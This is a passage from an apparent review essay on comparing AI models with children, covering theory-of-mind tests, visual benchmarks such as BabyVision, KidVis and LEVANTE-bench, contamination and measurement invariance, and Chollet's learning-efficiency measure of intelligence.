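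Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. He added that davinci-003 might not understand what "transparent" means. We could test this by asking it whether someone can see popcorn through clear plastic. But Kosinski's own controls provide better evidence, because they cover all 40 tasks and don't depend on transparency. With these controls, davinci-003's score fell from 60% on the revised stories to 20%, which supports Ullman's suspicion about that model. GPT-4's score fell much less, which suggests that it relied less on this shortcut.

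People don't always pass altered stories either. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the participants also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did even worse.

In the same study, the LLaMA2 models beat people only on the test of faux pas, remarks that offend someone because the speaker doesn't know something. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, this advantage turned out to be illusory. The models may have been biased toward answering that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT models did badly on the same test, but mainly because they tended not to commit to a conclusion.

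Hu, Sosa and Ullman think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Researchers who report success are usually making a level claim, that a model gives the same answers as people. Critics who alter the stories are usually testing a process claim, that it reaches those answers in the same way.

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter about Kosinski's study, draws a similar lesson from research on animals. It recommends testing further explanations, such as learned associations, and basing conclusions on several kinds of evidence rather than one type of story.

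### Children and models on the same stories

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues gave the same tests to 11 models and 73 children. The children came from two schools in the Netherlands; 37 were aged seven or eight, and 36 were nine or ten. The researchers kept the models' instructions close to the children's and did not tune the prompts.

The younger children read two kinds of false-belief story. In the simpler kind, Anne moves Sally's ball while Sally is away. In the harder kind, the children had to work out what one character believes about another character's belief. They also read stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings. For each story, they earned one point for a right answer and up to two more for a good explanation. The older children took a different test, with two long stories and true-or-false questions.

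Most models beat the younger children on the simpler false-belief stories, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stayed ahead on the harder ones. Davinci-003 scored low on both, although Kosinski had recently placed it at the level of seven-year-olds. Van Duijn and colleagues suspect the difference in question format explains the gap, because Kosinski had let the model complete a sentence, whereas they asked it open questions.

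The two age groups took different tests, so the study doesn't show how scores rise from age seven to ten and can't provide age equivalents. It does show which models scored above or below these 37 younger children on these stories. But typing an explanation is harder for a seven-year-old than for a model, so the children may have understood more than they wrote.

### Newer models

Three years later, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave these tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). All four models have since had successors. On the false-belief stories, every model got full marks except Grok-3-mini, which mixed up what two characters knew in one story. GPT-5 also correctly answered and explained all the stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm.

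A perfect score can't be converted into a useful age equivalent. Once children of some age get nearly everything right, older children do too, so a perfect score fits that age or any older one.

De Haan and colleagues then wrote new altered stories, because Ullman's could have been in the models' training data. The models did well on a successor to the popcorn story, in which Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but has a shoe brand on its label. Two other stories were much harder. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. The intended answer is that he looks on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. Every model got this wrong, and Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its summary of its reasoning.

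The researchers suggest that the models failed because a reader has to picture the room to realize that the flower is in plain view. If so, the models should succeed when the story states this outright. But they may have failed because the story ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which invites the reader to treat it as a false-belief story. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn more generally that someone watching a scene can ignore an irrelevant detail, but a reader assumes the writer had a reason to mention it. De Haan and colleagues did not give the new stories to people, so we don't know how many six-year-olds, or adults, would say "suitcase".

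### Controls for published tests

Claude's remark also shows how familiar these tests are. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most work on theory of mind in machines had used false-belief tests, usually the Sally-Anne story or the misleading-container story. Some newer benchmarks draw on the same published research, such as *CogToM* (2026), which includes tasks modelled on studies from the 1980s. Even a benchmark with new stories can reuse a plot that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data.

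Contamination can have different causes, and each needs its own control:

| Control | Example | What a drop in the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded item | Other names and objects, same plot | The model remembered the wording |
| New item | A different plot about a false belief | The model relied on a familiar plot |
| Look-alike with another answer | The bag is transparent | The model answered the story it expected |

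Van Duijn and colleagues used original, reworded and entirely new stories. Kosinski's true-belief controls and Ullman's alterations are look-alikes. New stories also need care, because they can give the answer away. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just by knowing that forks are usually kept there. Reversing such a story, as Kosinski did with his own, exposes this shortcut.

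Look-alikes can reveal a great deal that an average hides. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's 2025 results for OpenAI's o3-mini on a reworded set of stories based on the Sally-Anne test. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
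| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more effort, the model became almost perfect on false-belief questions, where the character is wrong, and much worse on true-belief questions, where the character is right. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown a great improvement, even though the average across both types did not change. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, got better at true-belief questions with more effort. Both models are old now, but any model that has learned to expect a mistaken character could show the same pattern as the first.

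A lower score on new items doesn't prove contamination, because the new items may be harder. Testing children on both sets can separate the two explanations. Suppose a model scores 95% on the published stories and 60% on new ones, while children who haven't seen either set score 80% and 75%. The new stories are slightly harder, but the model's score fell 30 points more than the children's, and memorization of the published stories is a likely reason.

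Even good new questions don't stay new. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe "training away", in which a company keeps updating a model on the questions it got wrong. The model's score rises, although its way of answering hasn't improved. Outsiders can't rule this out for a model they can use only through a company's servers, so Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend testing openly available models, whose internal numbers stay fixed.

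### Does the test measure the same thing in both?

A test can be free of contamination and still measure different things in children and models. Kosinski mentions an intelligence test item that poor children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. It measured reasoning in children who knew the word and vocabulary in those who didn't. Measurement invariance rules this out. It requires that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting an item right, whichever group they belong to:

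P(correct | θ, child) = P(correct | θ, model), for every item and every θ

Psychologists test this by comparing people who got the same score on the rest of the test. For the regatta item, they could take all the children who got 20 of the other 29 items right. If 70% of the richer children and 40% of the poorer ones pass the item, it favours the richer group. The researchers can drop it, or use it to describe each group separately. But the method can't detect something that makes every item harder for one group by the same amount, because that group will appear to have less ability. Presenting a whole test as text could have this effect on young children.

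Another problem with AI is that one model isn't a group, so researchers would need results from dozens of models, many of which would share training data or be versions of each other. For a single model, they can at least check whether its right and wrong answers fit the order of difficulty found in children, as in the Rasch example.

A high correlation between two tests doesn't show that they measure the same ability in models as in children. Kosinski found that models' scores on his two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, and suggested that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, might explain both. But most of his 11 models solved few or no tasks of either kind, while GPT-4 solved most of both. Almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across models that differ so much.

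If the items work the same way for the model and for children, a researcher can report, for example, that the model's estimated ability on this test is close to the median for six-year-olds. If they don't, it is better to report which items the model and the children passed.

### The case against human tests

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and design tests specifically for it. A psychological test is based on a theory about people and calibrated on a particular population. A child's score on a memory test is informative because psychologists have studied how such scores relate to other things that children do. Those relations can't be assumed to hold for a model. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as evidence of a human-like trait such as intelligence.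 They add that contamination, cultural bias and small changes to a prompt can distort the results.

The argument is persuasive against saying that a model has an IQ of 120 or a mental age of six, but weaker against comparing answers to particular questions. If most six-year-olds know where Sally will look for her ball and a model doesn't, they differ in that respect, whatever trait the question measures. Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests on AI without empirical validation, and checking for invariance is one form of validation. Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a test in another country, and they can check and revise its items instead of abandoning the comparison. A test designed only for AI couldn't show how a model compares with a child.

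In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet warned that developers can study a human intelligence test and program the solutions into their systems, but he thought the methods psychologists use to design tests could help build better tests for AI. For comparisons with children, this would mean writing new items, giving them to both children and models, and calculating norms from the results.

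### ChildAgentEval

In May 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues applied existing norms instead. Their paper, *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could act like a child of a given age, which might help it tutor children at their own level. Their benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten browser tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), a test that psychologists give to children individually. They told each model to act as someone aged 7, 10, 13 or 16 and compared its scores with the norms for that age.

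OpenAI's GPT-5.4, told to act as a sixteen-year-old, had this profile. The last column uses the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

| Area | Standard deviations from the average sixteen-year-old | IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal knowledge and reasoning | +2.47 | 137 |
| Working memory | +4.47 | 167 |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | −3.20 | 52 |
| Processing speed | −2.13 | 68 |
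| Full scale | +0.20 | 103 |

The full-scale score matches that of an ordinary sixteen-year-old, but hardly any sixteen-year-old has this profile. If scores follow a normal curve, only about one in 250,000 would do as well on working memory, and about one in 1,500 as badly on visual and abstract reasoning.

The exact figures are doubtful, however. The WISC's items are protected, so Shen and colleagues wrote their own, but they used the official norms, which record how children did on the official items. If the new memory items are easier, the memory score is too high. Shen and colleagues tested no children on the new items and calculated no confidence intervals. They also acknowledge that delays in the model's software affect its processing speed score.

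The testing procedure relies on models finding the same items hard as children do. As in a test for children, the program ends a task after a certain number of failures in a row, on the assumption that later items are harder. A model with the reverse pattern from the Rasch example would never reach the items it could solve. This rule may help explain odd results such as those of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, which scored 12% on vocabulary when told to be seven, 79% when told to be ten, and 24% when told to be sixteen.

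The unevenness is visible even without the norms. GPT-5.4 repeated every sequence of digits correctly but scored only 15% on a task about copying block patterns. Models also differ on the same items. On a task about finding pictures that belong together, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 79% and GPT-5.4 scored 21% when both were told to be sixteen years old.

Simply telling GPT-5.4 its age had little effect on its total score, which was 53% at age seven and 52% at age sixteen. Relative to the norms for each age, its score fell from 2.07 standard deviations above average to 0.20 above, because real children improve between those ages and the model did not.

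Shen and colleagues then gave the models restrictions for each age group, such as a simpler vocabulary, less memory and fewer steps of reasoning, based on recordings and writings of children and teenagers. GPT-5.4's total score now rose steadily with age, from 41% to 50%, although it repeated every digit sequence correctly even under the youngest group's restrictions. The rise shows that the restrictions lowered its scores more for younger ages, as intended. To show that the restricted model reasons like a seven-year-old, Shen and colleagues would need to compare its answers with children's answers to the same items and find that it fails the items seven-year-olds fail and gives similar wrong answers.

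## What have visual tests given to both children and models found?

Unlike ChildAgentEval, three studies from 2026 gave children and vision-language models the same picture-based questions. In all three, leading models struggled with some tasks that many children can manage. But one study tested three children and another tested 1,547, and they support quite different conclusions.

### BabyVision

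In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 388 questions, each about one picture. They chose 22 kinds of task based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, picked four or five example pictures for each, and searched the internet for similar ones. They dropped pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. In one question, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins, and the test-taker has to work out which bin each item goes in.

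Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 14.2%. The gap varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
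| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Unfold a cube | 77.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe these as abilities that people develop before language. Infants can tell shapes apart and follow a moving object, but it is hard to believe that people can unfold a cube or find a route on a metro map before they learn to talk. Both are among the 22 tasks, and the graduates failed more than a fifth of their attempts at unfolding a cube.

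The children took a much shorter test, with 20 questions to answer in a 45-minute class period. They all came from one school, with 20 children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12). On these questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently beat the average three-year-old, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. Most of the other leading models did worse than the three-year-olds.

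In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that Gemini scores 49.7, "lagging behind 6-year-old humans". This compares a score on 388 questions with the scores of children who answered 20. They also write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", but the three-year-olds did worse than Gemini.

The three-year-olds' score is probably the least reliable of the four. Three-year-olds can't read, and the questions in the full benchmark average 26 words. The description of the human tests omits who read the questions aloud and how the children answered. A class period is also a long time for a three-year-old to sit still, so some of their wrong answers may reflect boredom or confusion rather than poor vision.

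### What twenty questions can show

Suppose a model gets 9 of 20 questions right, or 45%. Another 20 questions of the same kinds might have been easier or harder for it. The standard error of a share p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.11. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 22 points either way, so the model might score anything from 23% to 67% on a very long test of the same kind. With all 388 questions, the margin would be 5 points. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, but this doesn't reduce the margin much, because the model gets the same questions each time.

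Testing children and models on the same questions removes some of this luck. If the 20 questions happen to be hard, they are probably hard for both, so the gap between their scores changes less than it would if they answered separate sets.

Using the same questions for the children and the model helps more if the same questions are hard for both. Suppose the six-year-olds average 65%, 20 points above the model, and their success rate varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the model had answered a different set of 20 questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about 24 points. With the same set, and a correlation of 0.5 between the model's results and the children's, the margin falls to about 19 points, just small enough to distinguish a 20-point gap from zero. With a correlation near zero, sharing the questions would hardly help.

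This margin applies to claims about visual ability in general. If we claim only that Gemini did worse than six-year-olds on these 20 questions, the choice of questions doesn't matter, and the main uncertainty is which children took part. If the scores of 20 children have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a 20-point gap is convincing. But most people who hear that a model sees worse than a six-year-old will take it as a claim about visual ability in general.

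Twenty questions can't cover all 22 kinds of task, so the study can't show which visual skills the six-year-olds had and the models lacked. The researchers could have learned more from the same class periods by giving each child a different set of questions. Twenty six-year-olds answering 20 questions each would produce 400 answers, about one for each question in the benchmark. The researchers could then have compared the children's average with Gemini's 49.7%.

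### Do models lose what they can't put into words?

Chen and colleagues also think that current models turn a picture into words before reasoning about it, and so lose anything that words can't capture, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the "verbalization bottleneck". Their examples come from Gemini's written reasoning. In the question about the bins, Gemini described the route of each line, switched lines at a crossing and matched two items to the wrong bins.

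These examples are suggestive, but a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong, as it was when Claude described carrying the one. Gemini's scores don't fit the explanation neatly either. It got 83.3% on one line-following task and 13.2% on another, though there are fewer than 18 questions per kind of task on average.

If describing lines in words is the problem, a model that draws its answer should follow them better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the answer on the picture. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right overall but failed every maze and every question about connecting lines. Chen and colleagues see promise in these results but caution against comparing them directly with the earlier scores. An image generator might also understand a maze but draw the route badly. Still, drawing didn't help with mazes or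 connecting lines, where it should have helped if words were the problem.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 new questions made in much the same way. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on visual tracking, the category that includes mazes and lines, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that tracking benefits least because it is the hardest skill to put into words. The drop is about as large as the normal variation between runs, so the experiment shows only that this training didn't improve tracking.

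### Scores since January

Developers soon began reporting much higher scores. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's AI service, published results for its K3 model and several competitors, all with Python. In August, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published results for its own models and Claude Opus 4.6. It reported separate scores with and without "CI", presumably a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs.

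| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5% |

The finding that leading models get about half of these questions right is already out of date. The best score with a code tool is now within four points of the adults' 94.1%. In January, the best open model that Chen and colleagues tested, with 235 billion parameters, scored 22.2%. By August, an open model about a ninth of that size scored 65.7% without a tool.

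The two columns measure different things, so the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's 81.2% doesn't by itself show that the newer model sees far better. Only the newer model had a code tool, and different companies ran the two tests. Kimi's table gives scores both with and without Python for several other visual benchmarks, but only scores with Python for BabyVision.

A code tool can make the comparison with children unfair, depending on how the model uses it. Enlarging part of a picture is fair, because a child can get the same help by leaning closer or using a magnifying glass. But a short program can also solve a maze by trying every path, or find the odd figure out by comparing images pixel by pixel. The program then does the tracking or comparing that the question was meant to test. Developers could show how much of the gain comes from such programs by publishing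 the code that the models wrote for each question.

The Qwen scores suggest that results depend a good deal on how well a model uses the tool. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B score almost the same without it, but Qwen3.8-27B gains 20 points from it and Qwen3.7-Plus only 6. The 15-point difference between their scores with the tool is therefore weak evidence of which one sees better.

Without a code tool, Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% on BabyVision and Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%, so tools can't explain the rise. On ERQA, a visual test of reasoning for robots, the improvement was much smaller, from 62.5% to 65.5%.

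One possible reason is that the newer model learned to follow lines and compare shapes, which ERQA may hardly require. Another is training on similar puzzles, and a third is contamination, because the BabyVision questions have been public since January. Qwen's page doesn't describe the training data. Chen and colleagues gained less than 5 points by training a model on 1,400 similar questions, so if practice explains a gain of 37 points, the newer model probably had far more of it. That would be easy to arrange, because a program can generate unlimited mazes and tangled lines. Employees of Alibaba and Moonshot AI also helped to create BabyVision, which isn't evidence of cheating but is a good reason for an outside team to retest the models on new questions.

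Practice alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. Many six-year-olds have done mazes and spot-the-difference puzzles in activity books, and a claim about their level or a model's only describes how well each does now. But practice affects what a score implies about other tasks. A six-year-old who can trace a tangled line can probably also follow a shoelace through a knot, while a model that has seen a million generated mazes may be good at mazes and little else. Researchers could check this with a kind of visual puzzle that neither the children nor the model's developers have seen before.

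The new scores also don't show that models have overtaken six-year-olds, because the developers report results on the full benchmark and the six-year-olds took only 20 questions. If those 20 were about as hard for Gemini as the full set, the six-year-olds would have scored around 70%. Qwen3.8-27B would then be slightly below them without a code tool and well above them with one. This is little more than a guess, because the margin of error on a 20-question test is large. Running the newer models on the children's 20 questions would take minutes and give a better answer.

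### Three children in KidVis

In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on ten visual tasks of 50 questions each. The tasks include following a path, finding numbers in a scrambled grid, reading a clock, and choosing the missing piece of a jigsaw. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. The best model tested, GPT-5, scored 67.33, but newer versions have long been available.

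The human baseline consisted of three children. Because the test had 500 questions, the choice of children is a more serious problem than the choice of questions. If the three had scored 93, 95 and 98, a standard calculation would put the average for all such children within about 6 points of 95, and a gap of 28 points would look secure. But the calculation assumes that the three were a random sample of six- and seven-year-olds, and Wang and colleagues do not say how they recruited them. If they chose children who liked puzzles, or whose parents worked at the university, the average could be far too high, and the margin of error would not account for this.

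Wang and colleagues call the children's score a "physiological" baseline and describe the tasks as instinctive. But clock reading is not instinctive, since children learn it from adults, often at about this age. Three children who had recently learned it at school would do much better than three who hadn't.

KidVis is more useful for finding where models are weak. GPT-5 scored lowest on visual tracking (48.00, against 95.78 for the children) and highest on visual memory (82.00, against 96.44). Tracking was also Gemini 3 Pro Preview's weakest category in BabyVision. Different teams wrote the two sets of questions, so the weakness is less likely to have come from one team's choice of pictures.

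The researchers also noticed that models often relied on what they knew instead of what the picture showed. For example, when a cat in a picture had five legs, models tended to answer that it had four. This is better evidence of how models reach their answers than a low score is, because relying on prior knowledge predicts a particular wrong answer. A count of each wrong answer would make the evidence stronger. If most were "four", prior knowledge would be the likely cause, whereas an even spread over three, four and six would suggest poor counting.

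A second finding in KidVis, a "Scaling Law Paradox", has weaker support. Wang and colleagues report that larger models don't reliably perform better, noting that Qwen3-VL scored 38.58 with 8 billion parameters but 36.27 with 30 billion. On 500 questions, a score at this level has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these two models may well be equally good.

### LEVANTE-bench

A much larger set of children's results comes from LEVANTE, an international project that measures children's learning with shared tasks. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The children gave 309,108 answers, about 200 each. Developmental psychologists had already checked that the tasks gave consistent and meaningful results for children.

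The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind, matrix reasoning and mental rotation. In the vocabulary and sentence tasks, the child chooses the picture that matches a word or sentence. In matrix reasoning, she picks the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In mental rotation, she sees a shape and decides which of two others is the same shape rotated and which is its mirror image.

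The software chose questions to suit each child, because most five-year-olds would give up on a test full of fractions. Older children got harder questions, so the children's raw percentages aren't comparable. Tan and colleagues used item response theory to estimate how every child would have done on every question, then compared models with children in three ways.

The relative difficulty of the six tasks was more similar to children's for larger and more accurate models. But even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other, mainly because the models scored high on vocabulary and very low on mental rotation. With only six tasks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant on a standard test, so small differences between models mean little.

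Within a task, the correlations between how hard questions were for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Compared with models, children were relatively good at addition and relatively bad at fractions and multiplication. The models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may work differently for models and children, which would violate measurement invariance. The small correlations suggest that giving children and models the same 20 questions, as in BabyVision, may remove little of the luck in which questions are chosen.

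**Which wrong answers people and models choose.** Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The researchers then compared how often the model chose each option with how often children of a given ability did. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the largest models best matched the most able children, and the smallest models best matched the least able, who were often the youngest. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

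### Do small models really make children's mistakes?

The last result would be good evidence about process if small models made the same mistakes as young children. But the measure that Tan and colleagues used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can also be low for other reasons. It is

D = Σ d ln(d/m)

where d is the share of children who choose an option, m is the share of the model's answers that choose it, and the sum covers all the options. A divergence of zero means a perfect match. If the model never chooses an option, m is zero and the formula breaks down, so the researchers added 10⁻¹² to each share. An invented question shows what this does:

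| Test-taker | A (right) | B | C | D | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | |
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 1.20 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.23 |
| A guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.42 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.1 |

Model 1 chooses B, the children's most common mistake, exactly as often as they do. Yet it gets a worse result than Model 2, which makes a different mistake most often, and worse even than someone who guesses. The whole difference comes from option C, which Model 1 never chose. This can easily happen by chance, because a model that picks an option one time in twenty has a 60% chance of not picking it in ten tries.

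The measure therefore favours test-takers whose answers are spread over all the options. Small models guess more, and so do children who find a question too hard. The smallest models may match the least able children partly because both are guessing. On mental rotation, all the models were close to guessing and their divergence from the children was low, which is consistent with this. Tan and colleagues note that more runs would give more precise estimates. It would also help to add a random guesser as a baseline and to check whether the model's most common wrong answer is also the children's.

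### Mental rotation and the choice of prompt

All the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on mental rotation. Tan and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help, using hints about mirror images, step-by-step reasoning and the majority answer from several attempts. The best result was 62.7%, from a small Qwen model, but it wasn't statistically significant once they allowed for the model's preference for certain answer positions. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning scored 59.0%, no more than such a preference could produce.

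Most of this work on prompts used small open models, and the commercial models in the main study, GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, now have successors. Given what happened to the BabyVision scores, today's models may no longer guess. The researchers also shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, whereas the KidVis pictures were at least 2,048 pixels on each side. If the shapes lost detail, the smaller size may explain some of the failure, which would be easy to test.

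On other tasks, the prompt made a large difference. The smallest Qwen model scored from 48.2% to 84.1% on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. Telling models they were experts raised one InternVL model's matrix reasoning score by 12.7 points and lowered a smaller one's by 20.3 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often hurt the smallest models, because they reached the output length limit before answering.

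Tan and colleagues chose one short prompt for all the main tests because it rarely did very badly with any model. Using a single prompt treats the models equally and avoids the lucky scores that can come from reporting only the best of many prompts. But a small model may score far below what it could achieve with a different prompt, so a claim that it is "below a five-year-old" in vocabulary could depend entirely on the prompt's wording.

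The study has two further limitations. Children took the tests at school in Colombia, in a laboratory in Canada and at home in Germany, and LEVANTE's rules discourage comparing children across the countries for this reason. The questions are also public, so models may have seen some in training. Tan and colleagues don't consider this critical because they aren't mainly comparing absolute scores. But contamination could also distort their other comparisons, because a question that a model has memorised becomes easy for it however hard children find it.

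LEVANTE-bench builds on earlier benchmarks, KiVA and DevBench. KiVA, from 2024, compared models with children on visual analogies. DevBench compared them on language tasks with pictures, and had already reported that weaker models made errors similar to those of less able children. DevBench also followed one model through its training, which Tan and colleagues could not repeat because the developers of the main model families hadn't released versions from partway through training. Both earlier benchmarks covered a narrower range of tasks than LEVANTE-bench, and the models they tested are now old.

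### Using the same answers to test level and process

BabyVision's strongest claim about performance level compares models with adults. Both answered the same 388 questions, and the original gap of 44 points was far larger than the margin of error. The comparison with six-year-olds covers only 20 questions and one school, and the KidVis comparison covers only three children. LEVANTE's data could support much better claims about level, such as the share of seven-year-olds who would outscore a given model in vocabulary. The tester would first have to show that the questions work the same way for children and models, and the differences between them on addition and fractions make this doubtful for mathematics.

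A claim about how children or models reach their answers needs evidence from their wrong answers. BabyVision has 253 questions with no list of options, which suit this well. Suppose a picture shows a stack of ten blocks, three of them hidden behind the others. A child who counts only the blocks she can see will answer seven. If a model also tends to answer seven, it is probably making the same mistake, but if its answers are scattered between five and fourteen, it has a different problem. If Chen and colleagues kept the children's answers, they could examine them in this way without testing anyone again.

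Process comparisons also fail when models answer every question correctly or are only guessing. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly, so Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate which questions were harder for these models. In mental rotation, the models were guessing, so their higher scores on solid shapes than on flat ones, the reverse of the children's pattern, may be noise.

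Once a model could do mental rotation fairly well, the task would become an interesting test of how the model reaches its answers. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed that people take longer to compare two shapes the further one has to turn to match the other, as if they were turning it in their minds. Researchers could vary the angle and record children's response times alongside the model's accuracy and the length of its reasoning. If larger angles made the task harder for both, they might be solving it in a similar way. A model that did equally well at every angle would be using some other method, even if its score matched a typical six-year-old's.

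## How can learning be compared when experience differs?

In the first section's example, the child's and the model's equal scores did not show how differently they had learned. Each got 45 of 50 sums right, but the child had needed only about 300 practice sums, while the model had seen every possible sum many times.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet explains why people tend to overlook differences in experience. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. We can't conclude the same about a chess program, because its developers may have written the skill into it or given it millions of practice games. Chollet argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill in this way, so a score alone doesn't show how well a system learns.

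### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The terms are:

- θ is the level of skill required on a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it.
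- C is a course of training, and p(C) is the chance that the system gets that course. The sum covers only courses that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses credit.
- GD is the generalization difficulty, or how much the system must add to what worked in practice to pass the test.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
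- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training.

Chollet measures the last three in lengths of computer programs. The information in a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a system already contains a fifth of that information before any training, P is 0.2. If the simplest method that works during practice also passes the test, GD is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

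Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with P = 0.2 and GD = 0.4 for both, but the first needs experience E = 0.6 and the second E = 1.8. Leaving out ω and θ, which are the same for both, the first has an efficiency of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5 and the second 0.4/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. The first is therefore two and a half times as efficient, although their test scores are equal. E can exceed 1 because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up. If a quick learner has absorbed everything after ten lessons, the next ninety add nothing to its E.

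Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it, and comparisons of learning need only this weaker claim.

### Why priors are hard to measure

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly for a child or a large model, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result. Even an approximation would require a full description of what a newborn's brain contains. Chollet concedes that quantifying priors would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks both can learn, up to a skill level both can reach. The system that needs less experience is then the more intelligent one.

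We must still decide which priors count. Chollet separates reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, from assumptions about how to learn and from knowledge about the world. He argues that a tester should correct for the knowledge but not for the assumptions about how to learn, because those are part of the intelligence being measured. He admits that the boundary between the two is a matter of degree. For example, a baby may expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to come out at the other end. If we class this as knowledge about objects, it is a head start that lowers her efficiency, but if we class it as part of how she learns, it counts in her favour.

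### How many words does a child hear?

Experience is easier to measure than priors, at least for language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. At those rates, a twelve-year-old would have heard between 14 million and 144 million words. A round figure of 100 million words by early adolescence is reasonable for a child who hears a lot of speech, but high for one who hears little.

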